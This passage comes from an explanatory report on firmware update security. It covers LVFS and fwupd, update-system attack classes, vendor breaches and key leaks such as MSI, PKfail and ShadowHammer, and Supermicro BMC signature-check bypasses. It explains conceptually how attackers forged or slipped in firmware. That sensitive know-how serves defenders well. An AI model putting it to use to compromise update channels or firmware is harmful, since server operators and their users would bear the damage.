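Hughes (2019), in *Improving the security model of the LVFS*, put about 90% of the service's vendors under this restriction. The rest were harder because some kinds of device report no such number, including drives that use the older ATA standard, start-up firmware, and parts that fwupd updates through Redfish, a standard interface to a server's BMC. Start-up firmware worried Hughes less because the computer checks the vendor's signature before installing it. Redfish matters more for clusters because it can reach many of a server's components through the BMC.

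fwupd has narrowed this gap since. fwupd's *Security Policy* now states as a general rule that vendors can upload only for devices with a matching ID, and Linuxiac's *Fwupd 2.1.9 Linux Firmware Updater Adds New Hardware Support* (2026) reports better identification of Redfish devices in October's release.

### Devices that check nothing themselves

Some devices accept unsigned firmware. *Firmware Attestation* (2018) gives the example of older Logitech Unifying receivers, the small USB plugs for wireless mice and keyboards. As a result, an attack called MouseJack was almost trivial to install on them. Newer receivers require firmware signed by Logitech.

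For such a device, only LVFS and fwupd check the update. Their checks protect its owner from a bad download but can't stop someone who already controls the server. The older NVIDIA cards that left the checking to the update tool had the same weakness.

LVFS notes publicly whether each update's firmware is signed. It doesn't count a simple checksum as a signature, because anyone can recalculate one, or encryption with a secret that every device contains, because someone who extracts the secret from one device can use it on all of them. An operator choosing between two network cards could look this up before buying.

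### The classic attacks on update systems

Attackers can misuse an update system in several ways without breaking any cryptography, and The Update Framework's *Security* lists the common ones. The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design for update systems that divides signing among several roles. The root role names the keys clients should trust, the targets role signs the list of files with their hashes, the snapshot role records which lists belong together, and the timestamp role signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is current. TUF's list of attacks is useful for evaluating LVFS, even though LVFS doesn't follow the TUF design.

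| Attack | What a CV-10 owner would face | Protection from LVFS and fwupd |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | The download server supplies an altered image. | Strong, because its hash doesn't match the signed catalogue. |
| Wrong file | The server supplies a genuine image for another card. | Strong, because the device identifiers don't match. |
| Rollback | The server presents version 3.1 or an old catalogue as new. | Good, as long as version numbers and dates are reliable. |
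| Freeze | The server keeps sending the catalogue from before 3.2 came out. | Partial, because the old catalogue still has a valid signature. |
| Mixing versions | The server combines catalogue entries from different dates. | Good, because one signature covers the whole catalogue. |
| Key theft | Someone signs a false catalogue with LVFS's key. | Weak in the service itself, so the device's own check has to stop it. |

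Rollback protection needs a reliable way to tell which version is newer. fwupd also updates the dbx, a list of start-up programs that a computer must refuse to run, and it used to work out the list's version by counting the entries from Microsoft. Then Microsoft published a newer list that removed more entries than it added, so the count fell and the new list looked like a rollback. Hughes fixed this in fwupd 2.0.4 by using dates instead. An administrator can still ask fwupd to install an older version, and the card's own minimum version then determines whether the installation succeeds.

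A freeze is harder to notice. If an attacker controls the server from which a cluster fetches its catalogue and keeps sending the one from May, the signature is valid and the catalogue is no older than the copy already on the machines, so fwupd reports that everything is up to date. Debian's manual for fwupd describes a setting for how often a machine fetches the catalogue's signature again, but this doesn't help if the server returns the same old signature each time. TUF gives its signed metadata an expiry date, so a client can detect when it has gone too long without an update. The fwupd security policy lists no such date among its protections. An outsider would have to get past the encrypted connection to LVFS, so the attacker is more likely to be someone inside the delivery network or the operator's own mirror.

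On servers, the start-up firmware and the BMC's firmware may work properly only in certain combinations, and a signed catalogue doesn't prevent a bad combination. Ubuntu's manual for fwupd describes a setting that names a "best known configuration", a set of versions tested together, and fwupd can upgrade or downgrade a machine's firmware to match it.

Stealing LVFS's key would be the most serious of these attacks, because the thief could write any vendor ID into a false catalogue and sign it, making the vendor ID check useless. TUF reduces this danger by requiring signatures from several keys and letting clients replace a stolen one. When LVFS introduced its certificates, *Shipping PKCS7 signed metadata and firmware* described a root certificate that could certify a new server certificate if someone compromised the old one. According to the newer fwupd documentation, there is no way to rotate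 or revoke keys. Both statements may be true, since certifying a new certificate doesn't make millions of machines stop trusting the old one. Either way, recovery would probably depend on Linux distributions shipping an updated fwupd package.

A Jcat file can hold several signatures, so a vendor can add its own beside the one from LVFS. The extra signature adds little protection by default, because fwupd cannot require, say, Dell's signature for Dell hardware, and its developers refuse to ship vendors' certificates with the program. Since 2022 LVFS has also entered its metadata in a transparency log, a public record meant to make later changes visible. The log would help outsiders discover a false catalogue if someone compares a machine's catalogue against it.

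### The abandoned storage bucket of 2020

Early versions of fwupd fetched the catalogue from a storage bucket, a named folder on Amazon's cloud service. The project moved elsewhere in 2018 and later deleted the bucket. Amazon lets anyone register an unused bucket name, and many machines still had the old address in their settings.

In May 2020 a security researcher registered the bucket's name. Over 26 days the bucket received more than 2.5 million requests from over 500,000 internet addresses, and the researcher estimated that at least 100,000 machines had sent them. The researcher published nothing from the bucket and handed it to the project.

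The signature check on the catalogue was meant to protect machines even if an attacker controlled the address, but the researcher had also found a flaw in that check (CVE-2020-10759) that dated back to 2015. fwupd accepted a file unless it found a bad signature, so it also accepted files in an unusual case where the list of signatures came back empty. Together, the two mistakes would have let an attacker offer malicious firmware to every machine still using the old address. The developers fixed the check within about a week.

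Red Hat's *CVE-2020-10759* gives a milder assessment, describing the bypass as theoretically possible but impractical on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 and 8 because LVFS was not in use there by default. That assessment is fair for Red Hat's customers, but Debian's older release did contain the abandoned address. Users had to approve each update, though, and devices that check signatures could have refused the malicious image. The case is still a warning for cluster operators, who tend to keep old system images for years and seldom check the addresses inside them.

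### The flaws that AI tools found in 2026

fwupd runs with full privileges and reads data from hundreds of kinds of device, so a mistake in how it reads a file or a USB message can be serious. The release notes for version 2.0.21, from June 2026, report fixes for over 250 potential security issues that "various AI security scanners" found in three months, according to NewReleases' *github fwupd/fwupd 2.0.21*. Ježek, in *Fwupd 2.0.21 řeší víc než 250 bezpečnostních chyb, nalezených pomocí AI*, a Czech news report, mentions Anthropic's Mythos as the kind of AI involved. The release notes name no product.

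The word "potential" matters because scanners also flag mistakes that nobody could exploit. Debian's *fwupd [main]* reproduces the notes for the newer 2.1 series, where most of the security fixes add missing limits on the size or position of data. A few concern trust directly, such as a change in version 2.1.4, from May, that restricts who can change the address from which fwupd gets its updates, "to prevent a supply-chain redirection".

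Version 2.1.7, released on 27 July, fixed a flaw that under certain conditions let fwupd use metadata before it had finished checking that it was trustworthy, according to the German trade site Digital Magazin. The release also stops other programs on the machine from forcing an installation through fwupd's internal interface. The release notes give few details, so it's hard to judge how easily anyone could have exploited the flaw.

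The OnlyTrusted setting predates fwupd 2.1.7, although the same report describes it as new in that version and advises administrators to switch it on. Ubuntu's manual for version 1.9.5 lists it as on by default and warns never to turn it off on a production machine. fwupd's signing instructions mention it too. The 2.1.7 release notes list the change as a bug fix, "Require trusted metadata when using OnlyTrusted". An administrator who has never changed the setting therefore only needs to install the newer version. The risk is a machine where a developer turned the setting off for a test and forgot to turn it back on.

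The version of fwupd a server runs depends on its Linux distribution. fwupd's developers support the 1.9 series until 1 January 2027 and the 2.0 series until the start of 2028. They recommend the 2.1 series to most users because it contains more of the security work.

### One maintainer and the 2026 sponsors

In a 2025 talk to people who run their own servers, Hughes said LVFS had 140 vendors and 120 million downloads, with about 60,000 more downloads each day. It covered 1,800 kinds of device, all of them laptops, desktops and accessories. LVFS had very few updates for servers, and no server maker officially used it. fwupd could already update servers from several makers through Redfish, so the main obstacle was that vendors were unwilling to upload the files.

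It's FOSS's *LVFS Has Turned Up the Heat on Vendors Who Won't Contribute* (2026) reports that Hughes is the service's only full-time developer, with no backup, and that the project handles security flaws on a best-effort basis because it has no dedicated response team. Red Hat pays Hughes's salary, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, pays for the servers. In 2025, Hughes wrote of wanting to take a two-week holiday without a laptop. Such thin staffing seems at least as worrying as any single flaw in the code, because the service can put firmware on tens of millions of machines.

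In August 2025 Hughes published a plan to make the largest users pay. Opening an account is still free, and a vendor can have up to 50,000 downloads and 50 uploads a month without charge. From April 2026 LVFS showed warnings on the pages of firmware over the limit. Under the plan, vendors that don't sponsor the project would lose some automated access in August and face limits on automated uploads in December.

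According to It's FOSS, the project needs two full-time engineers, or $400,000 to hire them, plus $30,000 for hosting. Dell and Lenovo became premier sponsors at $100,000 a year each, and Hughes announced in May 2026 that HP had joined them. NVIDIA followed in August, according to Tux Machines' *NVIDIA Joins Dell and HP in Supporting the Linux Vendor Firmware Service* (2026). With two smaller sponsors at $10,000 each, the fees come to $420,000 a year, close to the $430,000 needed. The project still has to find engineers who understand the work and can share it with Hughes.

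The Linux Foundation mentioned growing use in "enterprise and AI environments" when it announced the sponsors. NVIDIA is a sponsor, but it distributes its GPU-server firmware through its own portal and packages rather than LVFS.

LVFS, which began with optional updates, also became part of the change to Microsoft's 2023 certificates that affected NVIDIA's BlueField cards. Linux distributions and hardware makers settled on fwupd and LVFS to deliver the new certificates to existing machines, according to *[SRU] fwupd backports for KEK and db updates*, an Ubuntu bug report from 2026. Ubuntu needs the new certificates on those machines to keep sending them security updates for its first start-up program.

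### Windows Update and vendors' own portals

Windows Update works similarly. The vendor submits firmware packaged as a driver, Microsoft signs the package, and Windows passes the image to the computer's start-up firmware, which checks the vendor's signature before installing it. LVFS chose the cabinet format so that a vendor could send the same archive to both services. It keeps any Windows Update signatures in the archive, although Linux doesn't use them. Microsoft has far more staff than LVFS, but LVFS publishes its client's code and lets researchers scan its public firmware.

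If Corvane's customers download version 3.2 from Corvane's own portal, nobody can attack them by stealing LVFS's key. But each vendor then has to build its own defences against rollback and freezing, and customers can't easily tell how good those defences are. An operator with parts from six companies may also have six portals, six tools and six sets of release notes to follow. Hughes's talk quotes customers who find this miserable, including the French cloud company Scaleway, which calls working directly with an older BMC interface "a real nightmare". Hughes has an interest in the comparison, but the complaint is easy to believe.

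Portals can also require users to have a support contract or accept a licence agreement before downloading. LVFS does not show licence agreements, because nobody is present to accept one when thousands of machines update automatically overnight.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, applies to most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network, including servers and their parts. It will make some of these practices mandatory. Makers must be able to fix security flaws through updates and must distribute those updates securely and without delay. The updates must be free unless a business customer has agreed otherwise for a custom-made product. A portal that releases security fixes only to customers with a paid contract will be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

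Where technically feasible, makers must also supply security fixes separately from new features. This would suit cluster operators, who often put off an update because they don't want its other changes. Makers must normally support a product for at least five years, and they must keep each security update available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later. They must also produce a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product. LVFS can already extract such a list from an uploaded image and publish it.

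Under the Act as adopted in 2024, makers must report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours of learning about them. This duty starts on 11 September 2026 and covers products already on the market. The rules on updates start on 11 December 2027 and cover only products sold from then on or substantially modified afterwards. A GPU server installed in 2026 may therefore still be running in 2030 without its maker ever having had a duty under the Act to keep its firmware up to date.

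## Breached vendors, stolen signing keys and hijacked update servers

Even if every CV-10 checks its images perfectly, someone who breaks into Corvane may still get malicious firmware onto the cards. The damage depends on which of Corvane's systems they reach.

An attacker who controls only the download server can install altered images only on cards that don't check signatures. An attacker with a copy of the signing key can sign malicious firmware and deliver it by any route, such as a server they already control. An attacker who alters the firmware in the build system before it is signed needs neither the download server nor the key, because Corvane itself will sign the malicious image and publish it as a normal release.

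Attackers have breached vendors, stolen signing keys and hijacked update servers, but most of these attacks affected programs that run under an operating system rather than firmware. In the cases below, they tampered with an updater, a server security product and some website plugins, and stole keys that can sign firmware. In none of these cases is a vendor confirmed to have sent malicious firmware to its customers. This is only modestly reassuring, because malicious firmware is much harder to detect than a malicious program, and fewer people look for it.

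### The cPGuard update of November 2026

cPGuard is a security program for Linux web-hosting servers, made by a company called OPSSHIELD. It is ordinary server software, but its update channel works much like a firmware vendor's. Thousands of machines ask one place for new versions and install them with full privileges.

*cPGuard Update Hijack* (Alum, 2026) gives a timeline that draws on OPSSHIELD's own disclosure. An attacker began probing the company's billing portal at 15:38 UTC on 1 November, signed up for a free trial under a false name an hour later, and was running commands on the billing server by 22:58. At 02:04 the next morning, the attacker started uploading fake updates. Customers' servers began installing them four minutes later, and by 03:20 about 2,950 servers had run the attacker's script as root, the Linux account that controls the whole machine.

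That is about 41 servers a minute for 72 minutes. If the installations were evenly spread, a vendor that took an hour to notice the problem and pull the files would have spared only about 500 servers. OPSSHIELD took longer, and its *cPGuard security advisory* (2026) puts detection "within 12 hours" of the launch.

The 72 minutes may also be too short, because example log entries in the same advisory show a server installing one fake version after another between 02:46 and 12:46. OPSSHIELD warns that timestamps may differ, so the entries may be only illustrative, but a customer would be wise to search the whole day's log.

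The script copied password hashes, database passwords, the administrator's command history and the SSH keys that administrators use to log in to other machines. It also installed a backdoor. It sent the stolen data to OPSSHIELD's licensing server, where the attacker retrieved it. Alum notes that a firewall rule that trusts the vendor's servers would not have flagged this traffic. The same would be true of an AI cluster whose management network can reach only a short list of vendors' addresses.

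Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (2026) describes a stolen access key for the update storage and mentions no separate signing key. Antipov (2026), in *Обновление cPGuard за 72 минуты поставило бэкдор почти на 3000 Linux-серверов*, describes the theft of a key for publishing updates. If that key alone was enough to get the malicious update installed, customers' servers either didn't check signatures or accepted one that the attacker could produce. If the vendor had signed each release on a separate machine, with a key that the storage system never held, every server that checked signatures would have rejected the attacker's update.

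OPSSHIELD thinks AI tools explain how the attacker got from the first probe to the fake update in about ten hours, but it hasn't shown that this attacker used them. Whether or not the attacker did, a vendor that reviews its access logs once a day would have discovered the intrusion the next morning, after the fake update had run.

### Gigabyte's updater

In May 2023 the security company Eclypsium reported a related weakness in the start-up firmware of Gigabyte, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and servers. The firmware on 271 motherboard models placed a small program in Windows each time the computer started, and that program downloaded and ran more software from the internet. One of the download addresses used an unencrypted connection, and the program didn't properly check that the encrypted connections had reached Gigabyte's server. It also didn't check a signature before running the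 downloaded file.

An attacker who controlled a router between the computer and the internet might therefore have succeeded without breaking into Gigabyte. Reinstalling Windows wouldn't have helped for long, since the firmware would put the downloader back at the next start.

The firmware was genuine and worked as Gigabyte had designed it. Eclypsium had not confirmed that any particular attacker had used the weakness. The list consisted mainly of desktop boards. Within days Gigabyte released new firmware that checked the downloads' signatures and the server's identity. These checks would have prevented a hostile router or hijacked download server from giving the original downloader malicious software to run. Only computers that install the new firmware get this protection.

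### The MSI leak of 2023

MSI, another Taiwanese motherboard maker, lost keys that protect the firmware itself. A gang called Money Message stole data from the company in spring 2023 and asked for $4 million, according to Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*. When MSI didn't pay, the gang began publishing the data. Binarly, a firmware security company, searched it for signing keys and found many. Naked Security (2023) gives the counts:

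| Type of key | Keys leaked | Boards affected | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-signing key | 27 | 57 from MSI | Sign a malicious firmware update |
| Boot Guard key | 4 | 116 from MSI | Sign start-up code that passes the hardware's check |
| Intel debugging key | 1 | 11 from HP, Lenovo, Star Labs, AOPEN and CompuLab | Watch and change the firmware while it starts |

Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (July 2023) reports that the leaked Boot Guard keys affect 166 products. Binarly counted 116 in May, and other reports repeat that figure, so 166 could be a typo.

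Boot Guard, an Intel feature, checks the first piece of start-up firmware each time a computer starts. Like the CV-10, it relies on a hash of the maker's public key stored in fuses. Boot Guard should catch a malicious image even if a stolen image-signing key got it past the installation check. On boards where the Boot Guard key leaked too, an attacker could get past both checks.

MSI can retire an image-signing key and sign later updates with a new one, but boards without those updates will still accept the old key. It can't replace a Boot Guard key on a board it has already sold, because the key's hash is stored in fuses. Binarly warns that revoking such a key can take years or may be impossible by design. Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* quotes experts who share this concern.

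Vendors are usually advised to give each product its own key, and MSI had partly done so. Each leaked image-signing key covered about two boards, and each Boot Guard key 29. This would have limited the damage if the gang had stolen one key, but it stole them all at once. Separate keys help only if the vendor also stores them separately, preferably in HSMs.

According to Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)*, most tools for generating Boot Guard and similar signing keys expect to read the private key itself. A company that uses them that way has to keep the key somewhere readable, where a thief may be able to read it too. Binarly's main disagreement with Intel is about enforcement. Intel's instructions to board makers may be good, but Binarly sees no one checking whether shipped products follow them.

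Binarly had found a similar problem earlier, after a September 2022 leak from LCFC, a manufacturing company in the Lenovo group, exposed Boot Guard keys in source code for an Intel platform. It found devices from Intel and Supermicro that relied on one of the leaked keys. Binarly suggested that Intel might be generating keys for manufacturers, but Intel has said that manufacturers generate their own. Another possibility is that the key came with sample code and several companies shipped products without replacing it. Supermicro is a large supplier of GPU servers, so operators buying from it have good reason to ask which Boot Guard key a board uses.

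There is no public evidence that anyone used MSI's keys to attack a customer. Binarly compared the firmware on MSI's website with earlier releases and found no malicious changes, which is good evidence that the gang didn't tamper with MSI's public downloads. But the comparison is little help in detecting a forged image sent directly to a chosen victim, which seems the more likely use of a stolen key.

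MSI told customers to download firmware only from its official website. This protects people who might otherwise install a file from a forum, but not a server that an intruder already controls, because the intruder can supply a forged image directly.

### PKfail

In July 2024, Binarly named another key problem PKfail. It concerns the Platform Key, the top key in UEFI Secure Boot. Start-up firmware uses Secure Boot to decide whether an operating system's first program may run. Someone with the private half of the Platform Key can authorise changes to the computer's trust store.

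AMI, a company that writes start-up firmware for many computer makers, included a test Platform Key in the sample code it gave them. The key's certificate carried warnings such as "DO NOT TRUST", and each maker was supposed to replace the key with its own, but many didn't. Binarly found test keys in more than 800 products from companies including Acer, Dell, Fujitsu, Gigabyte, HP, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro. The affected firmware dated from 2012 to 2024.

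For most of that time, the danger was that too many people at too many companies had access to the keys. Then someone posted one of the private keys in a public code repository, in a file with a four-character password. An attacker with administrator control of an affected computer could use that key to add their own key to the trust store. The computer would then accept the attacker's malicious start-up program as genuine and run it before loading the operating system.

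An attacker with the leaked Platform Key could hide code where the operating system's own security tools might not detect it. The key doesn't let anyone sign a firmware image, however, and on a board with a properly protected Boot Guard key, the hardware would still reject altered start-up firmware.

Binarly later set up a public scanner, and people submitted 10,095 different firmware images. Of these, 791 (about 8%) contained a key meant only for testing. The affected machines included servers, laptops, cash machines and voting machines. The submissions weren't a random sample, so the share among firmware in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

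A separate Platform Key for each manufacturer would have confined the leak to one company, and a key for each product would have confined it further. An automatic check before release that refused any image containing a known test key could have prevented the problem. LVFS tests for leftover text of this kind, but only in firmware that vendors upload there. Revocation is easier than with Boot Guard because the firmware can rewrite the storage that holds the Platform Key. A maker can put a proper key into an update, which the owner then has to install.

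### NVIDIA's certificates in 2022

In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA. The group leaked company data and the credentials of more than 71,000 employees, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia gets a 10-day 'ransomware' countdown* (2026). The leak also included two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates and their private keys.

NVIDIA had used the stolen certificates to sign Windows programs and drivers, the software through which an operating system controls a piece of hardware. Other people soon used them to sign hacking tools and malware, which made the files look as though they came from NVIDIA. GPUs don't use these certificates to check their own firmware, so the theft didn't allow anyone to forge GPU firmware.

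Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018. That should have prevented their use on new files, but Windows made an exception for drivers signed under certain old certificates so that older hardware would keep working. Administrators could block the stolen certificates with a Windows security policy, but a careless policy risked blocking genuine NVIDIA drivers too.

NVIDIA had no obvious reason to keep private keys that it could no longer use for new releases. If it had destroyed them when the certificates expired, the thieves would have had nothing to sign with. Keeping the keys in an HSM would also have stopped the thieves from signing, unless they could reach the HSM too. Firmware vendors have even more reason to destroy old keys, because a device's start-up code usually ignores expiry dates.

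### eMudhra's guessable keys

eMudhra is an Indian certificate authority, a company that browsers and operating systems rely on to confirm who owns a public key. In a case from October 2026, a researcher known only as Wayne worked out the secret keys for eight of its intermediate certificates without having to steal them, and proved it by signing a short message with each key, according to Hackaday.

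eMudhra's secret keys were whole numbers below 250, but a key of this kind should be a random number more than a hundred digits long. eMudhra created the keys in April 2025, about a year and a half before Wayne's report, and anyone could have worked them out from the public certificates since then. Six of the eight keys were for websites. The other two were for code signing, so someone who guessed them could have issued a certificate in the name of any software company.

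Google blocked the certificates in Chrome within two hours of the report, and Mozilla took less than three. No forged website certificates appeared in the public logs where authorities record the certificates they issue, and Hackaday concludes that users of modern browsers were never at risk. The logs are less reassuring about the two code-signing keys, because they exist for website certificates and a forged code-signing certificate could have existed without appearing in them.

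Many programs never check whether an authority's certificate has been revoked, and they will keep trusting the guessable keys until someone updates their built-in list of authorities. The developers of the Go programming language blocked the eight bad keys in its standard library, but this protects a Go program only after someone rebuilds it with the new version. Hackaday's main concern is cameras, appliances and other devices that download their own code.

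The CV-10 would not have been affected, because its fuses hold a hash of Corvane's own root key and it does not rely on outside authorities. A less careful vendor might let its installation tool accept any file with a signature from a recognised authority. If that tool recognised eMudhra's root for code signing, it could have accepted an attacker's forged file. Another vendor might rely on an encrypted connection to the download server and not sign the files. An attacker on the network could then have used one of the six website keys to impersonate the server.

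eMudhra could have caught the mistake by testing each key before certifying it. A good HSM generates keys from a proper source of randomness and would have made such tiny numbers practically impossible. Public logs for code signing would also have let software companies search for certificates in their names that they had never requested.

### ASUS Live Update

ASUS, a Taiwanese computer maker, installs a program called Live Update on most of its computers that fetches new drivers, applications and start-up firmware. Between June and November 2018, attackers used ASUS's own download servers to distribute altered copies of the program that carried valid ASUS signatures. The Russian security company Kaspersky discovered the operation in January 2019, named it ShadowHammer, and announced it in March.

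More than 57,000 of Kaspersky's customers had installed an altered copy. Kaspersky extrapolated from these customers to estimate that the total could be over a million, so the figure is uncertain.

The malicious code compared the network card's address with a built-in list of about 600 targets and downloaded a second program only if it found a match. Kaspersky never obtained that second program because the attackers' server had shut down before Kaspersky found the operation. The narrow list made the attack hard to discover, because a researcher who tested the updater on an ordinary laptop would have seen nothing unusual.

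The attackers changed the updater, not any firmware image. The updater had permission to install start-up firmware, which made it useful to control, but nobody has shown that the attackers used it for that.

The attackers had altered an ASUS program from 2015 and given it a new signature. Kaspersky's researchers thought this meant the attackers could get files signed but couldn't build new versions of the program. If that is right, an HSM might not have stopped them, since it would have signed whatever the signing system sent it. Requiring two people to approve each signature would have given ASUS a better chance of catching the attack. An approver might have asked why a three-year-old program needed signing again, provided the request showed more than the file's hash.

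With a public log of every ASUS signature, the company could have compared the log with its own list of releases and found the extra entries during the roughly five months the attack ran.

Kaspersky also criticised ASUS's response, saying that the company kept signing its own files with one of the two certificates for at least a month after the warning, and that neither had been revoked when the story became public. Revoking a certificate can disrupt a company's other products, because Windows may then distrust genuine programs signed with it. If ASUS had used a separate certificate for Live Update, it could have revoked that one quickly with little effect on its other products.

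### Tampering during the build

The attackers who broke into SolarWinds, an American software company, went further than those at ASUS. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program for monitoring large networks. In early 2020 the attackers ran a program on the company's build server that swapped in a malicious source file while Orion was compiling and then restored the original, so engineers who read the source code saw nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the resulting software and later said that up to 18,000 customers had installed an affected version.

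Smaller vendors face the same problem. Wordfence's *PSA* (2026) describes an attack on ShapedPlugin, which makes add-ons for WordPress websites and has more than 400,000 active installations of its free products. The attackers got into its build and distribution systems and added a back door to the paid versions, which customers received through the official update channel. Those customers had followed security advice by buying a licence and installing updates straight from the vendor.

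An attacker can also tamper with firmware through the vendor's suppliers. If a chip company delivers part of the CV-10's firmware already compiled, an attacker inside that company can reach every CV-10 without touching Corvane's network. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* points out that the attacker has to do this only once, because the factory copies the same image onto a whole production run. The paper's own malware stayed inactive until it received a trigger, so it would pass a test of the device's normal functions. The researchers developed it in a closed laboratory with technical help from the sensor's vendor, so it shows what such code could do but is not evidence that anyone has planted it in a product.

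Most of the protections that help against stolen keys do little here. Corvane's HSM would sign the malicious image, two approvers would see a release that had passed its tests, and a public log would contain a genuine Corvane signature. Separate keys would limit the damage only if the malicious code were in one product's build and not in a library that many products share.

A reproducible build would help much more. At SolarWinds, a second team compiling the same source on clean machines would have got a different hash from the one the infected build server produced, which would have been a reason to stop the release. For compiled parts from a supplier, Corvane would have to ask the supplier to make the same comparison, and a small customer may lack the influence to insist.

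### NVIDIA's inquiry into a partner

On 18 November 2026 a ransomware group called The Gentlemen listed NVIDIA on its website and started a countdown of about ten days. NVIDIA confirmed that it was investigating a possible breach at another company (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is investigating possible third-party data breach*). It said it had found no indication that its own systems or networks were affected. A researcher at the news site Cybernews, quoted by Gulf News, said the claim should be "taken with a grain of salt". Gulf News also reports that researchers think the group has exaggerated its attacks before.

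The deadline passed on 28 November, apparently without payment. Infobae's *Un grupo de ransomware afirma haber robado 650 GB de datos* (2026) reports that the group then published more samples of what it said was stolen data.

On 3 December a second group, INC Ransom, claimed to have about 650 GB of NVIDIA's data from 2019 to 2026 and gave the company 21 days to respond. According to Cybernews' *Nvidia hit by hackers*, the claimed data includes firmware and debugging materials for start-up firmware, BMCs and CPLDs, as well as documents about NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin platform and joint projects with Oracle and Meta. INC Ransom posted 25 screenshots, some with confidential NVIDIA watermarks. NVIDIA had not confirmed the claim by 4 December.

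INC Ransom says its break-in is new, but TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (2026) reports suspicion that the group may have simply repackaged The Gentlemen's archive. Another Cybernews researcher, who reviewed INC Ransom's post, found references to Ingrasys, an NVIDIA supplier. These references are consistent with a breach at a partner but don't prove one.

INC Ransom's list doesn't include signing keys, and nobody has reported tampering with an NVIDIA update. If the claim is true, the most immediate risk to operators is that attackers could study the stolen material to find firmware flaws. Debugging materials could be especially useful because they may explain how a part behaves before its normal protections are active.

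Still, the missing entry in the list is not reliable evidence of safety, because leaked keys can be hard to find. The Boot Guard keys in the 2022 LCFC leak were inside source code, and researchers had to search for them. NVIDIA's most important keys should be in HSMs at NVIDIA, beyond the reach of anyone who breaks into a supplier. But a company that builds server boards may hold its own keys for the start-up firmware or BMCs it makes. If those keys were stolen, the servers' operators would depend on that company to find out which keys it had lost and replace them.

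## Devices that accept an image they should reject

Even if Corvane keeps its signing key secure, its cards can still accept images they should reject. The CV-10 checks each image with a program that Corvane's engineers wrote, and that program can have bugs. In the four cases below, researchers found ways to make a device run code it should have refused, without stealing a signing key. There is no public evidence that attackers had used these methods on anyone.

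### The image that supplied its own checklist

Administrators can upload new firmware for a server's BMC through the BMC's web page. On Supermicro's boards, the BMC checks the upload before installing it. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes this check in three steps. The BMC reads Supermicro's public key from the firmware it is already running. It then computes one hash over all the parts of the uploaded file that Supermicro is supposed to have signed. Finally, it tests whether the signature in the file matches that hash.

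Supermicro signs its BMC firmware images with strong algorithms, SHA-512 and RSA-4096. The weakness was in how the BMC determined which parts to hash. An image contains a start-up program, a kernel (the core of the BMC's operating system), files and space for settings. Supermicro can't sign the settings because they differ between machines, so a table in the image lists the parts and marks which ones the signature covers. The BMC took this table from the uploaded file, so whoever made the file could choose which parts the BMC checked.

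The BMC used a table in the firmware image to decide which parts of the image to hash. An attacker could alter this table so that the BMC hashed Supermicro's genuine content, found that the signature matched, and then installed and ran something else. The genuine table was among the signed parts, which should have protected it, but the BMC didn't check that the table it read was the one it hashed.

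NVIDIA's offensive security team, which attacks products in order to find their flaws, discovered the problem. Supermicro disclosed it in January 2025 as CVE-2024-10237 (a CVE number is a public identifier for a security flaw). The same team found two places where an oversized value in the uploaded file could overrun the memory set aside for it, and a simple size check fixed each of those. The table was much harder to fix:

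| Flaw | Public since | Why the BMC accepted a malicious image |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | January 2025 | It used whatever table the file supplied. |
| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | Supermicro's fix limited what the table could contain, but the BMC could still pick up a substitute table. |
| CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | A different version of the check, on other boards, also trusted the table in the file. |
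| CVE-2025-12006 | January 2026 | The fix for CVE-2025-7937 required the table to be in one place but didn't require the signature to cover it. |
| CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | The fix for CVE-2025-6198 accepted a signature that covered only a sliver of the table. |

Binarly found every flaw in the table after the original. Its *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* had already warned in July 2025 that Supermicro's fix wouldn't stop every variant, and reported that hundreds of Supermicro products had the flaws NVIDIA's team found.

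CVE-2025-6198 is the most worrying of the five because the board Binarly tested, the X13SEM-F, has a root of trust for its BMC. The root of trust should have caught a malicious image at the next start, even if the image had passed the installation check. Binarly's altered kernel ran anyway because the start-up check covered only the BMC's bootloader, the small program that loads the kernel, and nothing then checked the kernel. On another board, the X12STL-F, Binarly found that Supermicro hadn't switched on the root of trust, although the chip supported it. Someone with physical access could rewrite the BMC's storage chip directly, and the BMC would run the result.

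*Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reports that on the X12STW-F board, the firmware version that fixed CVE-2025-7937 also removed the checks Supermicro had added for CVE-2024-10237. As a result, Binarly could again put its own entries in the table.

The January 2026 firmware finally requires the table to be in a fixed place and the signature to cover all of it, so any change to the table changes the hash. Ivanov reviewed the new code and concluded that it works, after "more than a year and three iterations of the full release cycle". Ivanov still had two reservations:

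- Supermicro hasn't changed its signing key, so the vulnerable older images still carry valid signatures. The new firmware refuses them only because their parts are in places that it no longer allows. This works, but a version counter like the CV-10's would do the job on purpose. Before the fixes, Binarly had been able to move an X13SEM-F from version 01.04.15 back to 01.02.33.
- On the X13SEM-F, the original check ran in a protected environment, separate from the BMC's ordinary software. The new check runs in the ordinary software. An attacker who already has full control of the BMC could potentially skip it.

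An attacker needed administrator access to the server's operating system or to the BMC's web page to use any of these flaws. Binarly judged that CVE-2024-10237 could give such an attacker "complete and persistent control of both the BMC system and the main server OS". Supermicro rated the two September 2025 flaws as high severity, 7.2 out of 10, and said it was "not aware of any malicious exploitation of these vulnerabilities in the wild". Its notice lists 33 boards affected by CVE-2025-7937 and nearly 100 products affected by CVE-2025-6198. The affected products include the X12DPG-OA6, which Supermicro builds into GPU servers.

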